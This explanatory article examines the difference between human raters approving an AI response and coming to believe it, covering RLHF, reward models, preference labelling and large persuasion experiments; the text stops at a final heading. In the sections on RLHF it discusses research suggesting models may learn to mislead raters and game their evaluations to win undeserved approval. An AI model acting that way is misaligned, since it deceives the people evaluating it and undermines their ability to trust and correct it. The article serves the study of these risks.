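# Approving an AI response and believing what it says: two different outcomes

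## What it means to approve an answer and what it means to believe it

People who read an AI system's response can judge it good and can come to believe what it says. These reactions often occur together, but they are different outcomes, and researchers measure them differently. Companies that build chatbots measure judgements of quality by showing a person two responses and recording which one the person prefers. They then use these records in training. Researchers who study persuasion measure changes in belief. They have some people talk with a chatbot about a disputed question, then compare their views with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

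Persuasion experiments have become evidence in a debate about training AI systems. The worry is that if these systems can change people's minds, they may learn to get good ratings they don't deserve, which would make the ratings unreliable. How far this worry holds depends on how closely approving of a response is connected to believing it.

Approving of a response means judging it good, or better than another response. Adopting a claim means coming to believe it, or becoming more confident in it, because of a response that asserts it. A geologist who reads an AI-written paragraph on plate tectonics may believe every sentence without adopting any of the claims, because she already believed them. Adoption also comes in degrees. If a response raises someone's confidence in a claim from 30% to 45%, they have adopted it to some extent, even though they still think it is probably false.

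Approval is also a belief, namely that one response is better than another, but it is a belief about the text. Adoption concerns the text's subject, and a reader can form a firm view of the text without changing their mind about its subject.

Adoption includes accepting claims about values as well as facts, but it doesn't include actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to believe that the land is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species, or press them towards the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Either would be adoption. The person might also be short of time and have the AI draft a public comment that misstates their position. That could do real harm, but it wouldn't be adoption because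 nobody's mind would have changed.

### Two answers about knuckles

Suppose a developer pays a rater to compare responses, and the rater is 70% sure that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A user asks whether it does, and the rater sees two answers. Answer A curtly says no and gives the evidence. Answer B is warm. It praises the user for looking after their hands, says yes, cracking wears out the joints, and suggests gentle stretches.

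The evidence favours A. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis* (2011), deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano compared people aged 50 to 89 whose X-rays showed osteoarthritis in the right hand with people whose X-rays did not. Among the 215 who returned a questionnaire, 18.0% of those with the disease cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of years of cracking made no detectable difference. Everyone in the sample had needed a hand X-ray, so it does not represent the general public, but the result agrees with the two earlier studies that the paper reviews.

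Although B is wrong, it is plausible. deWeber and colleagues themselves give the mechanical argument for it: in laboratory tests, the force that cracks a knuckle exceeds the level that can damage cartilage, and the collapse of gas bubbles in the joint resembles a process that wears down ship propellers. A fluent writer could make that sound convincing. Over half of us crack our knuckles, according to Arthritis UK's *Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?* (2025), which makes the habit common enough for many raters to have an opinion about it.

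Suppose that reading the two answers either leaves the rater at 70% or brings them down to 40%. A fall to 40% means they have gone from 30% to 60% sure of A's claim, so they have adopted it. This change is the net effect of A's evidence and any pull B had in the other direction. The rater may then choose either answer.

| | Belief that cracking causes arthritis falls from 70% to 40% | Belief stays at 70% |
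|---|---|---|
| Rater picks A | The evidence convinces them, and they prefer the answer that supplied it | They like A's clarity and still think it is probably wrong |
| Rater picks B | A's evidence convinces them, but they prefer B's manner | They keep their belief and prefer B, perhaps because it matches |

The rater who moves to 40% can still reasonably pick B. At 40% they still give B a fair chance of being right, and they may think a worried user would get more from the friendlier answer. The record of their choice will show only that B beat A, so nobody who reads it later could tell that A had changed the rater's mind.

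A rater who picks A but stays at 70% is just as easy to explain. They want short answers with sources, and A is one, so they give it credit for form while doubting its content. Taking the recorded choice as a sign that A had persuaded them would be the opposite mistake.

A belief can also influence a choice without changing. A rater who stays at 70% may pick B because B agrees with them. They have not adopted the belief from B, because they held it before reading either answer.

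Approval also depends on how raters interpret their instructions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychometrics between a construct, which is what a measurement is meant to capture, and the indicator used to measure it. In the paper's example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Of the two knuckle answers, the first rater would prefer A, while the other two would probably prefer B for its kind words and stretches. All three could change their beliefs in exactly the same way and still disagree about which answer was better, because each understood "helpful" differently.

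Experimental ratings also suggest that people can like an adviser without fully trusting it. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated AI advisers as more persuasive and likeable than plain hints, but also as more likely to be mistaken. Participants rated advisers rather than choosing between two answers, so the results fit the table only loosely, but they are a reason not to treat a favourable impression as proof of belief.

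### How training on human feedback works

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. At this stage it can continue a passage but is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a strong model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a treaty on plant varieties.

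To get from there to a chatbot, developers combine several methods, which they call post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that made human approval important. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model write many new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

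Suppose the knuckle rater picks B. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice of B as a preference label. The reward model learns from many such labels to give higher scores to the kind of response raters choose, using a formula that relates the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other. If raters keep choosing answers like B, warmer answers will score higher. In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of raters, so the language model gets warmer even on questions no rater has seen.

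There are several places here where a score can come away from what the developer wanted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities, each of which assigns a number to a response:

- $R^{*}$ is what the developer truly wants, such as the correctness of an answer. Finding it out usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale.
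- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that individual people give, typically under time pressure.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the cheap automatic stand-in for those ratings that training actually uses, such as the score from a reward model.

If correctness is the goal, $R^{*}$ is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. $R^{\text{human}}$ depends on who is rating, and $R^{\text{train}}$ depends on what the reward model has learned from earlier raters. Training directly increases only $R^{\text{train}}$. None of the three measures belief change, so a developer could run the whole process without learning whether any rater had changed their mind.

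RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert describes it alongside training on example responses and a newer method that rewards a model when its output passes an automatic check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals, which are scores that training pushes a model to raise. The company's considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback has kept a central role even as developers have added training data that AI systems generate from written principles. Approval therefore still affects how these systems turn out, along with other signals.

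### The argument from persuasiveness

The distinction between approval and adoption matters because it bears on an argument about whether this kind of training can keep working. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps.

1. Human approval is useful as a training signal only while it depends on the quality of the responses.
2. Experiments show that AI systems can change what people believe.
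3. So a sufficiently capable AI system could win people's approval regardless of the quality of its responses.

If the third step is right, approval loses its value for training such a system, because a good score would no longer be a sign of a good response.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that RLHF depends on people judging AI outputs accurately, for instance on how factual or safe they are. Once AI systems exceed people's ability to evaluate them, unreliable feedback may reward behaviour that looks good but isn't. This can happen without any persuasion, since a rater who is tired or lacks the relevant knowledge can give unreliable feedback.

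People usually support the second step with large persuasion experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 persuasive conversations, in which AI models made more than 466,000 fact-checkable claims. Larger models tended to be more persuasive when post-training was the same, and models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with information. According to the paper, further gains in persuasiveness are likely to come more from new post-training methods than from larger models. This gives the argument some urgency, because post-training is also where developers use human approval.

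Research on RLHF itself supports the third step. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates the difficulties that developers could fix within RLHF from those that would require a different method. It counts choosing and training better raters as fixable, but places the possibility that models mislead people, and so game their evaluations, in the second group, because people will always be fallible and training pushes models to exploit their mistakes. Wen and colleagues connect the same worry to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less accurate once it becomes a target. They argue that a model in training may learn to convince people it is right even when it is wrong, because convincing them earns a higher reward.

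The second step, however, is about adoption, while the conclusion is about approval, so the argument also needs the premise that an AI system able to change a person's belief about a subject can thereby get that person to rate its response more highly. In the knuckle case, suppose a system can reliably lower raters' confidence from 70% to 40% with an answer like A. This wins approval only if those raters then pick A, and some of them may prefer B for its manner. Another system could win approval with answers like B without changing any rater's belief.

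How closely approval follows belief depends on what the rater is judging. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, "human approval" means how often evaluators consider an output correct, so an evaluator whom the model convinces that its answer is right will almost automatically approve it. A rater choosing the more helpful of two answers about knuckles has other things to weigh, and may be persuaded by one answer but choose the other.

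## How persuasion experiments measure a change of belief

Persuasion researchers compare groups to find out whether a message changed people's minds. Asking people what they think only after they see the message isn't enough, because they may have thought it all along. Asking before and after isn't enough either, because people's answers drift for reasons unrelated to the message.

### The design and the arithmetic

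In a typical experiment, every participant rates how strongly they believe a claim, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assign people at random to a treated group, which gets the persuasive message or conversation, or to a control group, which gets something unrelated. Both groups rate the claim again. The effect of the message is the difference between their average final ratings:

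$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's mean rating at the end. Suppose 200 people rate the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Half then talk with a chatbot that argues against the claim, and the other half talk with it about cats.

| | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 60 | 42 | −18 |
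| Control group | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The effect is 42 − 55 = −13, so the chatbot lowered belief in the claim by 13 points. Without the control group, a researcher would have attributed the full 18-point drop to the chatbot. Belief would have fallen by the other five points anyway, perhaps because answering the same question twice made people more cautious.

The error can be larger if researchers recruit people for their strong views, for example by inviting only those who rated the claim above 80. Some of these people firmly believe it, but others picked a high number on a whim and will pick a lower one next time, so the average will fall even if nobody tries to persuade them. The error can also hide a real effect. If a newspaper scare about knuckles raised everyone's rating by 10 points between the two measurements, a chatbot that lowered belief by 10 points would seem to have done nothing.

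The first ratings don't appear in the formula because random assignment already makes the groups alike on average. Researchers still collect these ratings because people's beliefs usually differ far more than a short conversation changes them. Adjusting for each person's first rating removes much of that variation and makes the estimate more precise.

The result is an average over the group. An effect of 13 points could mean that everyone's belief shifted by 13 points, or that a quarter of people shifted by 52 and the rest did not change. Nobody can measure the effect on a single person directly, because that person would have to be in both groups at once.

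### A large experiment with 19 AI models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) applies this design in three online experiments with 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so the sample was 42,357 different people, all adults in the UK.

Each participant got one of 707 political positions. One was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants used 0–100 scales to say whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" scores so that a higher number always meant more support.

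People in the treated group then discussed the policy with an AI model for up to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The model had instructions to persuade the person of the position, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed, and not to reveal this goal. Most of the control group also chatted with an AI model, but about subjects such as dogs, cats or phones. Comparing the two groups therefore removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI model or answering the same questions twice.

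The table gives the effects of some of the models. It leaves out versions that the team made more persuasive, for instance with a reward model trained on belief change.

| Model | Experiment | Effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B (very small) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3 | 8.6 | 7.8 to 9.4 |
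| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.1 | 7.9 to 10.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 9.7 to 11.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3 | 11.8 | 11.0 to 12.6 |

These results cover only models from early 2025 or earlier. They also include people who already agreed with the position and had little room to move up. Across the conditions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who initially disagreed. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training, the averages were 15.9 and 26.1.

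The format also affects how much people's views change. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. A rater who reads two finished answers is probably more like the reader of that message than like someone nine minutes into a conversation.

Dropouts can distort the result. For example, if people annoyed by the AI quit before the final questions, the treated group will look more persuaded than it was. In the third experiment, 4.5% of those assigned to Grok-3 gave no final rating, compared with 2.0% of the control group. The team therefore repeated its analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original view. The effect of the March version of GPT-4o fell from 11.8 to 11.5 points, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

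### How much was left after a month

The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again a month later. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% of the original effect), and in another from 9.0 to 3.8 (42%). These figures cover only people who answered both times. They are also averages, and would be the same if everyone had kept part of their change or if a minority had kept all of it.

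The written message's effect fell by about half over a month, from 6.1 points to 3.0, which was a smaller proportional drop than the conversation's. Conversation had a clear advantage on the day, but a month later the two were almost level.

How far these results apply to ordinary life is less clear. The sample was not representative of the UK, although weighting it by age, sex and education made little difference. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the conditions did not resemble a real campaign, because the participants were paid, all lived in one country, and had given consent after a briefing. People outside a survey may also be unwilling to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

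### Do participants just say what researchers want to hear?

Someone who rates a policy such as net zero, hears a chatbot argue for it and then sees the same questions again can probably guess what the study is about. They might then report a change that hasn't happened, to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control group doesn't remove this effect, because people who chatted about an unrelated topic like cats have no reason to think the researchers want them to support the policy more. The measured difference between the groups would therefore include any change that treated participants reported only to be helpful.

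Researchers can test whether participants give the answers they think are wanted by telling a random half of them what result the researchers expect. If participants do this, the effect should be larger in the half that knows. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* reports this test in five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people the purpose made no difference to the effects.

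*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same result for a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. Its participants came from Prolific, the recruitment site that Hackenburg and colleagues also used. The information changed what participants thought the hypothesis was, so they could have acted on what they learned, but their behaviour, judgements and attitudes stayed the same.

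These results are reassuring, but they may not hold for chatbots, because none of the experiments had participants argue with an AI system. People may concede to a conversation partner more readily than they try to please a researcher they never meet. The list of supplementary analyses in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* includes no test of this kind.

The study's results give some reason to doubt that politeness explains much of the measured change. Participants had the same set-up and the same repeated questions whichever model they got, so they had much the same chance of guessing the study's purpose. If they had changed their answers mainly to please the researchers, the models should have had similar effects. The smallest model had almost no effect, though it may have written too badly for people to see what it was arguing for. The gap of about three points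 between two versions of GPT-4o is better evidence, because both could argue clearly.

The month-long follow-up is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the points that disappeared could have been real changes of belief that faded or answers that never reflected a change of belief. Momentary politeness doesn't easily explain the three or four points that lasted the month.

### Beliefs, attitudes and actions

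Studies that report "persuasion" record different things. With the net zero policy, a researcher could ask people how likely it is to raise heating bills, which is a belief about a fact, or how certain they are of their answer. The researcher could also ask whether they support the policy, which is an attitude, or whether they plan to vote for a party that promises it, which is an intention. Or the researcher could find out what they do, which is behaviour.

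A change in someone's beliefs about a policy need not change their support for it. Someone may come to believe that net zero would cost less than they had thought and still oppose it. The scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used combines support for a policy with a prediction about its consequences, so a rise of nine points could reflect a change in either or both.

Of these outcomes, only changes in beliefs, certainty and attitudes count as adoption. Intentions and behaviour can change without adoption. For example, a quiz player who has no idea of the answer may follow a chatbot's suggestion while still thinking it is probably wrong.

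Most research measures attitudes but not intentions or behaviour. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies. By their classification, ten comparisons concern attitudes, one concerns an intention and one concerns behaviour (how often people complied with the persuader in a quiz). But two of those ten use ratings of how effective a message seemed, which don't measure change. Hölbling and colleagues think differences in what studies measure may partly explain why their results vary so much.

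Results from persuasion experiments can look comparable when they measure different things. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average in Canada and Poland, and moved Americans' opinions on legalising psychedelics by roughly 10 to 14 points. The first result measures opinions of a politician and the second opinions of a policy, and neither measures how people vote. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment that came closer to measuring a decision by asking participants to divide up a budget. Republicans who had talked with a liberal-leaning chatbot gave more to education and welfare and less to public safety.

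### Becoming surer without changing sides

People can adopt a belief to different degrees, so *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) recorded how far people moved as well as whether they changed sides. The 304 participants, all in the United States, rated a statement on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response and rated the statement again. Some statements were factual, and the AI response to these was always correct. Others were opinions, and the response supported the participant's view half the time. Participants could not choose 50, so every rating was on one side or the other.

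Let $x$ be the rating minus 50. Its sign gives the person's side and its size gives the strength of their belief. Let $a$ be +1 if the AI response supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. The measure is then

$$\text{belief shift} = a \cdot (x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

which is positive when someone moves towards the AI's position. Suppose a person rates the knuckle claim at 70, reads a response that denies it, and moves to 40. Then $x$ goes from 20 to −10, and the shift is −1 × (−10 − 20) = 30 points. The person has also changed sides, which Wu and colleagues record separately as a belief switch. If the person had moved only to 55, the shift would be 15 with no switch.

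Wu and colleagues sorted all the responses into five outcomes. The examples in the table all start from a rating of 70.

| Outcome | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip: crosses over to the AI's side | Falls to 40 after the AI denies the claim | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement: already agrees and becomes surer | Rises to 85 after the AI supports the claim | 28.7% |
| Weakening: still disagrees but is less sure | Falls to 55 after the AI denies the claim | 9.0% |
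| Unchanged | Stays at 70 | 22.1% |
| Deviation: moves away from the AI's side | Rises to 80 after the AI denies the claim | 19.3% |

Reinforcement was the most common outcome. Reinforcement and weakening together made up almost 38% of responses, and a study that recorded only which side people were on would have counted all of these as no change.

The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion. Wu and colleagues varied how confident the AI responses sounded. Neutral responses moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position and highly confident ones 13.2, compared with 10.6 for hesitant ones. But only the neutral responses made people more likely to change sides than the hesitant ones did. A researcher who looked only at switches would therefore conclude that a highly confident tone was no more persuasive than a hesitant one.

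Many of the 19.3% who moved away from the AI's position had misread its response, though some probably distrusted it, since deviation was most common after hesitant responses. After each response, participants said which side they thought it took, and in 9.8% of cases they were wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the side that participants thought the AI had taken, deviation fell to 12.2%. Some participants who seemed to reject the AI's position were therefore moving toward what they thought it was. A rater could also misread a response and approve of it for making a claim that it actually denies.

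This experiment had no control group that rated statements twice without reading an AI response, so some of the change in the table may be ordinary drift. The slider also showed people their earlier rating, which could have anchored them to it or encouraged them to make a visible adjustment. Comparisons between tones are more reliable, because any drift should have affected all the tones about equally.

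### No comparison, and usually only one side

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had a conversation and reported their views, without choosing between responses. They also rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and how well they felt understood. These ratings are closer to approval, but even participants who had more than one conversation didn't have to say which was better. A developer therefore can't use an effect size to tell which response people would choose.

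In large persuasion experiments, the AI models are usually instructed to argue for one side, whereas an assistant in ordinary use mostly answers questions and has no instruction to persuade anyone. The experiments show that a model can change minds when told to, which is a good reason to worry about its use in political campaigns. They are weaker evidence about what a model does when it is only trying to give an answer that people will like.

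The size of an effect also doesn't depend on whether the change was for the better. In the factual part of the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after people read the AI responses. Those people changed their beliefs because an AI system told them something true. If they had then approved of the response for that reason, their approval would have been the kind a developer wants to train on.

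## What a preference label records

A preference label records only a small part of a rater's reaction to two responses. Tracing a label from the rater's instructions to the reward model shows which part it records and why a change in the rater's beliefs can be lost.

### What developers ask raters to weigh

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, is an early public account of OpenAI's labelling. About 40 contractors compared outputs for the company. They prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but in the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". A rater could therefore pick the friendly, wrong answer about knuckles in training and reject it in the evaluation without changing their opinion of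 it.

The written instructions for those evaluations also included a question for borderline cases: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". People can often answer that without deciding whether they believe either output.

More recent instructions are longer and cover accuracy in more detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for some 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA collected and released. Raters first score each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then compare the two responses, giving most weight to overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should matter only when everything else is equal.

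Under the guidelines, raters should judge errors by their overall impact, not their number. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the response that names Spain, because the user asked for the winner. The resulting label favours a response with two false claims, and a rater could give that label while believing both claims or neither.

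Raters may use a search engine to check facts, but not AI tools. A rater who looks up the research on knuckles should mark answer A "much better", the option for cases such as when one answer is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake. But a rater might also mark B "much better" in good faith, relying on memory.

### What raters see, click and leave behind

A rater usually reads an answer to somebody else's question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that what the user meant may differ from what the rater thinks they meant. In the NVIDIA data, the rater sees the conversation so far and two candidate replies, which average about 1,700 characters each. They then choose one of seven options:

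| Option | Stored score |
|---|---|
| Response 1 is much better | −3 |
| Response 1 is better | −2 |
| Response 1 is slightly better | −1 |
| Response 2 is slightly better | 1 |
| Response 2 is better | 2 |
| Response 2 is much better | 3 |
| Neither response is valid | −100 |

Three to five people rate each pair. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most closely, average them and round to the nearest whole number. Suppose five raters compare answers A and B, where negative scores favor A and positive scores favor B, and they give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. The three closest scores are 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.33 and round to 2. The combined label records that B is better, but not that two of the five raters preferred A.

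Wang and colleagues discard some pairs before they reach the reward model. They drop a pair if any rater marks both responses invalid, if even the three closest scores are more than two points apart, or if the average score rounds to zero. The remaining scores agree very well, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but the team attributes this partly to the filtering.

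Raters also explain their choice in a sentence or two. These explanations could show that a rater changed their mind, but the guidelines tell raters to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". About half of the explanations contain words about correctness, about half contain words about clarity, and almost a third mention length or detail. The correctness words include "complete" and "informative", so they don't always refer to whether something is true.

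Some researchers have tried to recover more of the process behind a rater's choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds estimates of where raters look as they read. In one of its examples, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and the rater chose a response that says mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The rater's gaze lingered on that remark. They may have found it funny or confusing, but it's hard to imagine they believed it. An ordinary label would record only that they chose this response.

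### Turning choices into scores

Developers commonly turn labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, $r$, and relates the difference between two scores to the probability that a rater picks one response over the other:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose a reward model gives the curt, correct answer A a score of 0.2 and the warm, wrong answer B a score of 1.2. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is −1, so the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, and the probability that the rater picks B is about 73%. Equal scores would give each answer 50%. A two-point difference would give the higher-scoring answer 88%, and a three-point difference would give it 95%.

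Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices more probable. In this example, if a rater picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's with a strength of only 0.27, because the model had already given B a probability of 0.73. If the rater picks A, training raises A's score and lowers B's with a strength of 0.73. If 73 out of every 100 raters pick B, these adjustments balance when B's score is about one point higher than A's.

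When labels record only the winner, a one-point lead for B reflects how often people pick B, not how much they like it. Seventy-three raters who slightly prefer B have the same effect as 73 who strongly prefer it.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses at once. It then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so misjudging one response can affect eight comparisons.

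### When both answers make the same false claim

Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. Suppose answers A and B both say that the cracking noise comes from bones rubbing together, which is false. If this claim changes each score by $c$, the difference is

$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$$

and the probability of each choice stays the same, whatever $c$ is:

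| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer makes the claim | 0.2 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Both make it, and raters like it | 0.7 | 1.7 | 73% |
| Both make it, and raters dislike it | −0.3 | 0.7 | 73% |
| Only A makes it, and raters like it | 0.7 | 1.2 | 62% |

Suppose the rater thought there was a 20% chance that bones make the noise, and after reading the claim twice thinks the chance is 80%. The rater now holds a false belief, but their label is the same as if they had ignored the claim. A persuasion experiment would detect the change. If people who read the answers ended at 80% on average and the control group at 20%, the effect would be 60 percentage points.

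The claim's effect cancels out exactly only if it helps or hurts both answers equally. If A presents the claim more convincingly, for example by inventing a source, A might gain more from it than B. A rater who recognises the error might also mark neither response valid, and the NVIDIA process would then discard the pair.

Scoring each response separately can record an error that both responses share, which a choice between them would miss. For example, the NVIDIA guidelines include a box for "Contains incorrect information", which a rater could tick for both responses. But a rater who believes the false claim has no reason to tick the box.

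Other comparisons may supply the missing information. If some answers in the dataset make the claim about bones and others don't, the reward model can learn whether raters favour it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the features that vary between paired responses "measurable preferences". In their example, if both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the labels cannot show which values raters prefer. Similarly, if all of a developer's models make the same mistake, the labels don't teach the reward model to penalise it.

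How developers generate the responses affects what we can learn from the labels. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from OpenAI's own partly trained models, whereas each NVIDIA pair came from two different models. Two different models are probably less likely to make the same mistake, although both could still repeat a popular myth.

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so OpenAI set zero at the average score of answers its contractors had written. A score of 1.2 means that the model predicts raters will probably prefer the answer to one that scores lower, not that the answer is good or true in any absolute sense.

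### What raters reward in practice

Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict raters' choices in seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to break down the difference between two responses into a few recognisable features, such as whether one used more emojis. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

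Preferences depended heavily on who was choosing and where. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, headings and lists raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of paid comparisons, raters tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Reddit users favoured definitive answers, but raters in PRISM, who discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, disliked responses that stated definitive opinions.

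Some of these patterns are not evidence about what raters believe. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. The raters seem to have objected to the digression, and could still have agreed with what it said.

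Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate raters' choices on them. Their findings are therefore of little use in estimating how often raters would choose B over A in the knuckle example. They do show that tone and format can have a large influence on raters' choices when no answer is simply right.

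Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors, and that raters were more likely to miss them in assertive responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also says that paired comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses. It recommends combining these comparisons with other feedback, including separate ratings and written demonstrations.

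*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how far two judgements of the same text can diverge. In the study, 100 university students compared pairs of answers to questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. One answer in each pair was by a real user. In 134 pairs, the other was an AI model's answer before any of the revisions that the team also tested. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's, and which they would "prefer to like or endorse".

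Most students judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of these pairs, but most preferred it in 60.4%. The published percentages imply that the majority preferred the AI answer while judging the other one more human in 74 of the 134 pairs, and preferred the other answer while judging the AI one more human in only two.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that answering one question may have influenced the other, since both appeared on the same page. They also didn't measure belief. Still, someone who had only the preference labels might have wrongly guessed that the students found the AI answers more human. Inferring from a preference label that a rater believed a response involves a similar guess.

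### When a rater has no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters, unlike those in the examples so far, have no prior preference for the label to record. Some answer because the task requires an answer, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

The clearest examples come from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one rater gave three different scores, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the AI model offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Because the team chose these cases for their inconsistent scores, the results do not show how common the problem is.

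A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how consistent raters are. Its raters scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, and some of the requests meant the same thing in different words. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Most raters were more consistent. Scores for equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. These percentages come from only three pairs of requests.

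Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affected the overall verdicts. They divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This result is weaker evidence about preference labels than it may appear, because it concerns separate harm scores and most preference labels come from comparing two responses. According to *Tracing How Annotators Think*, comparisons tend to vary less between raters than separate ratings do, though they still vary a good deal. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

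Their measure of consistency also has a problem. It compares how much a person's scores vary among requests on the same theme with how much they vary overall, but requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a high score to everything about self-harm will look consistent, while someone who distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous one may look inconsistent and will give lower scores on average. Part of the 13-point difference could therefore reflect careful judgement by the supposedly unreliable raters.

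### Can bad labels average out?

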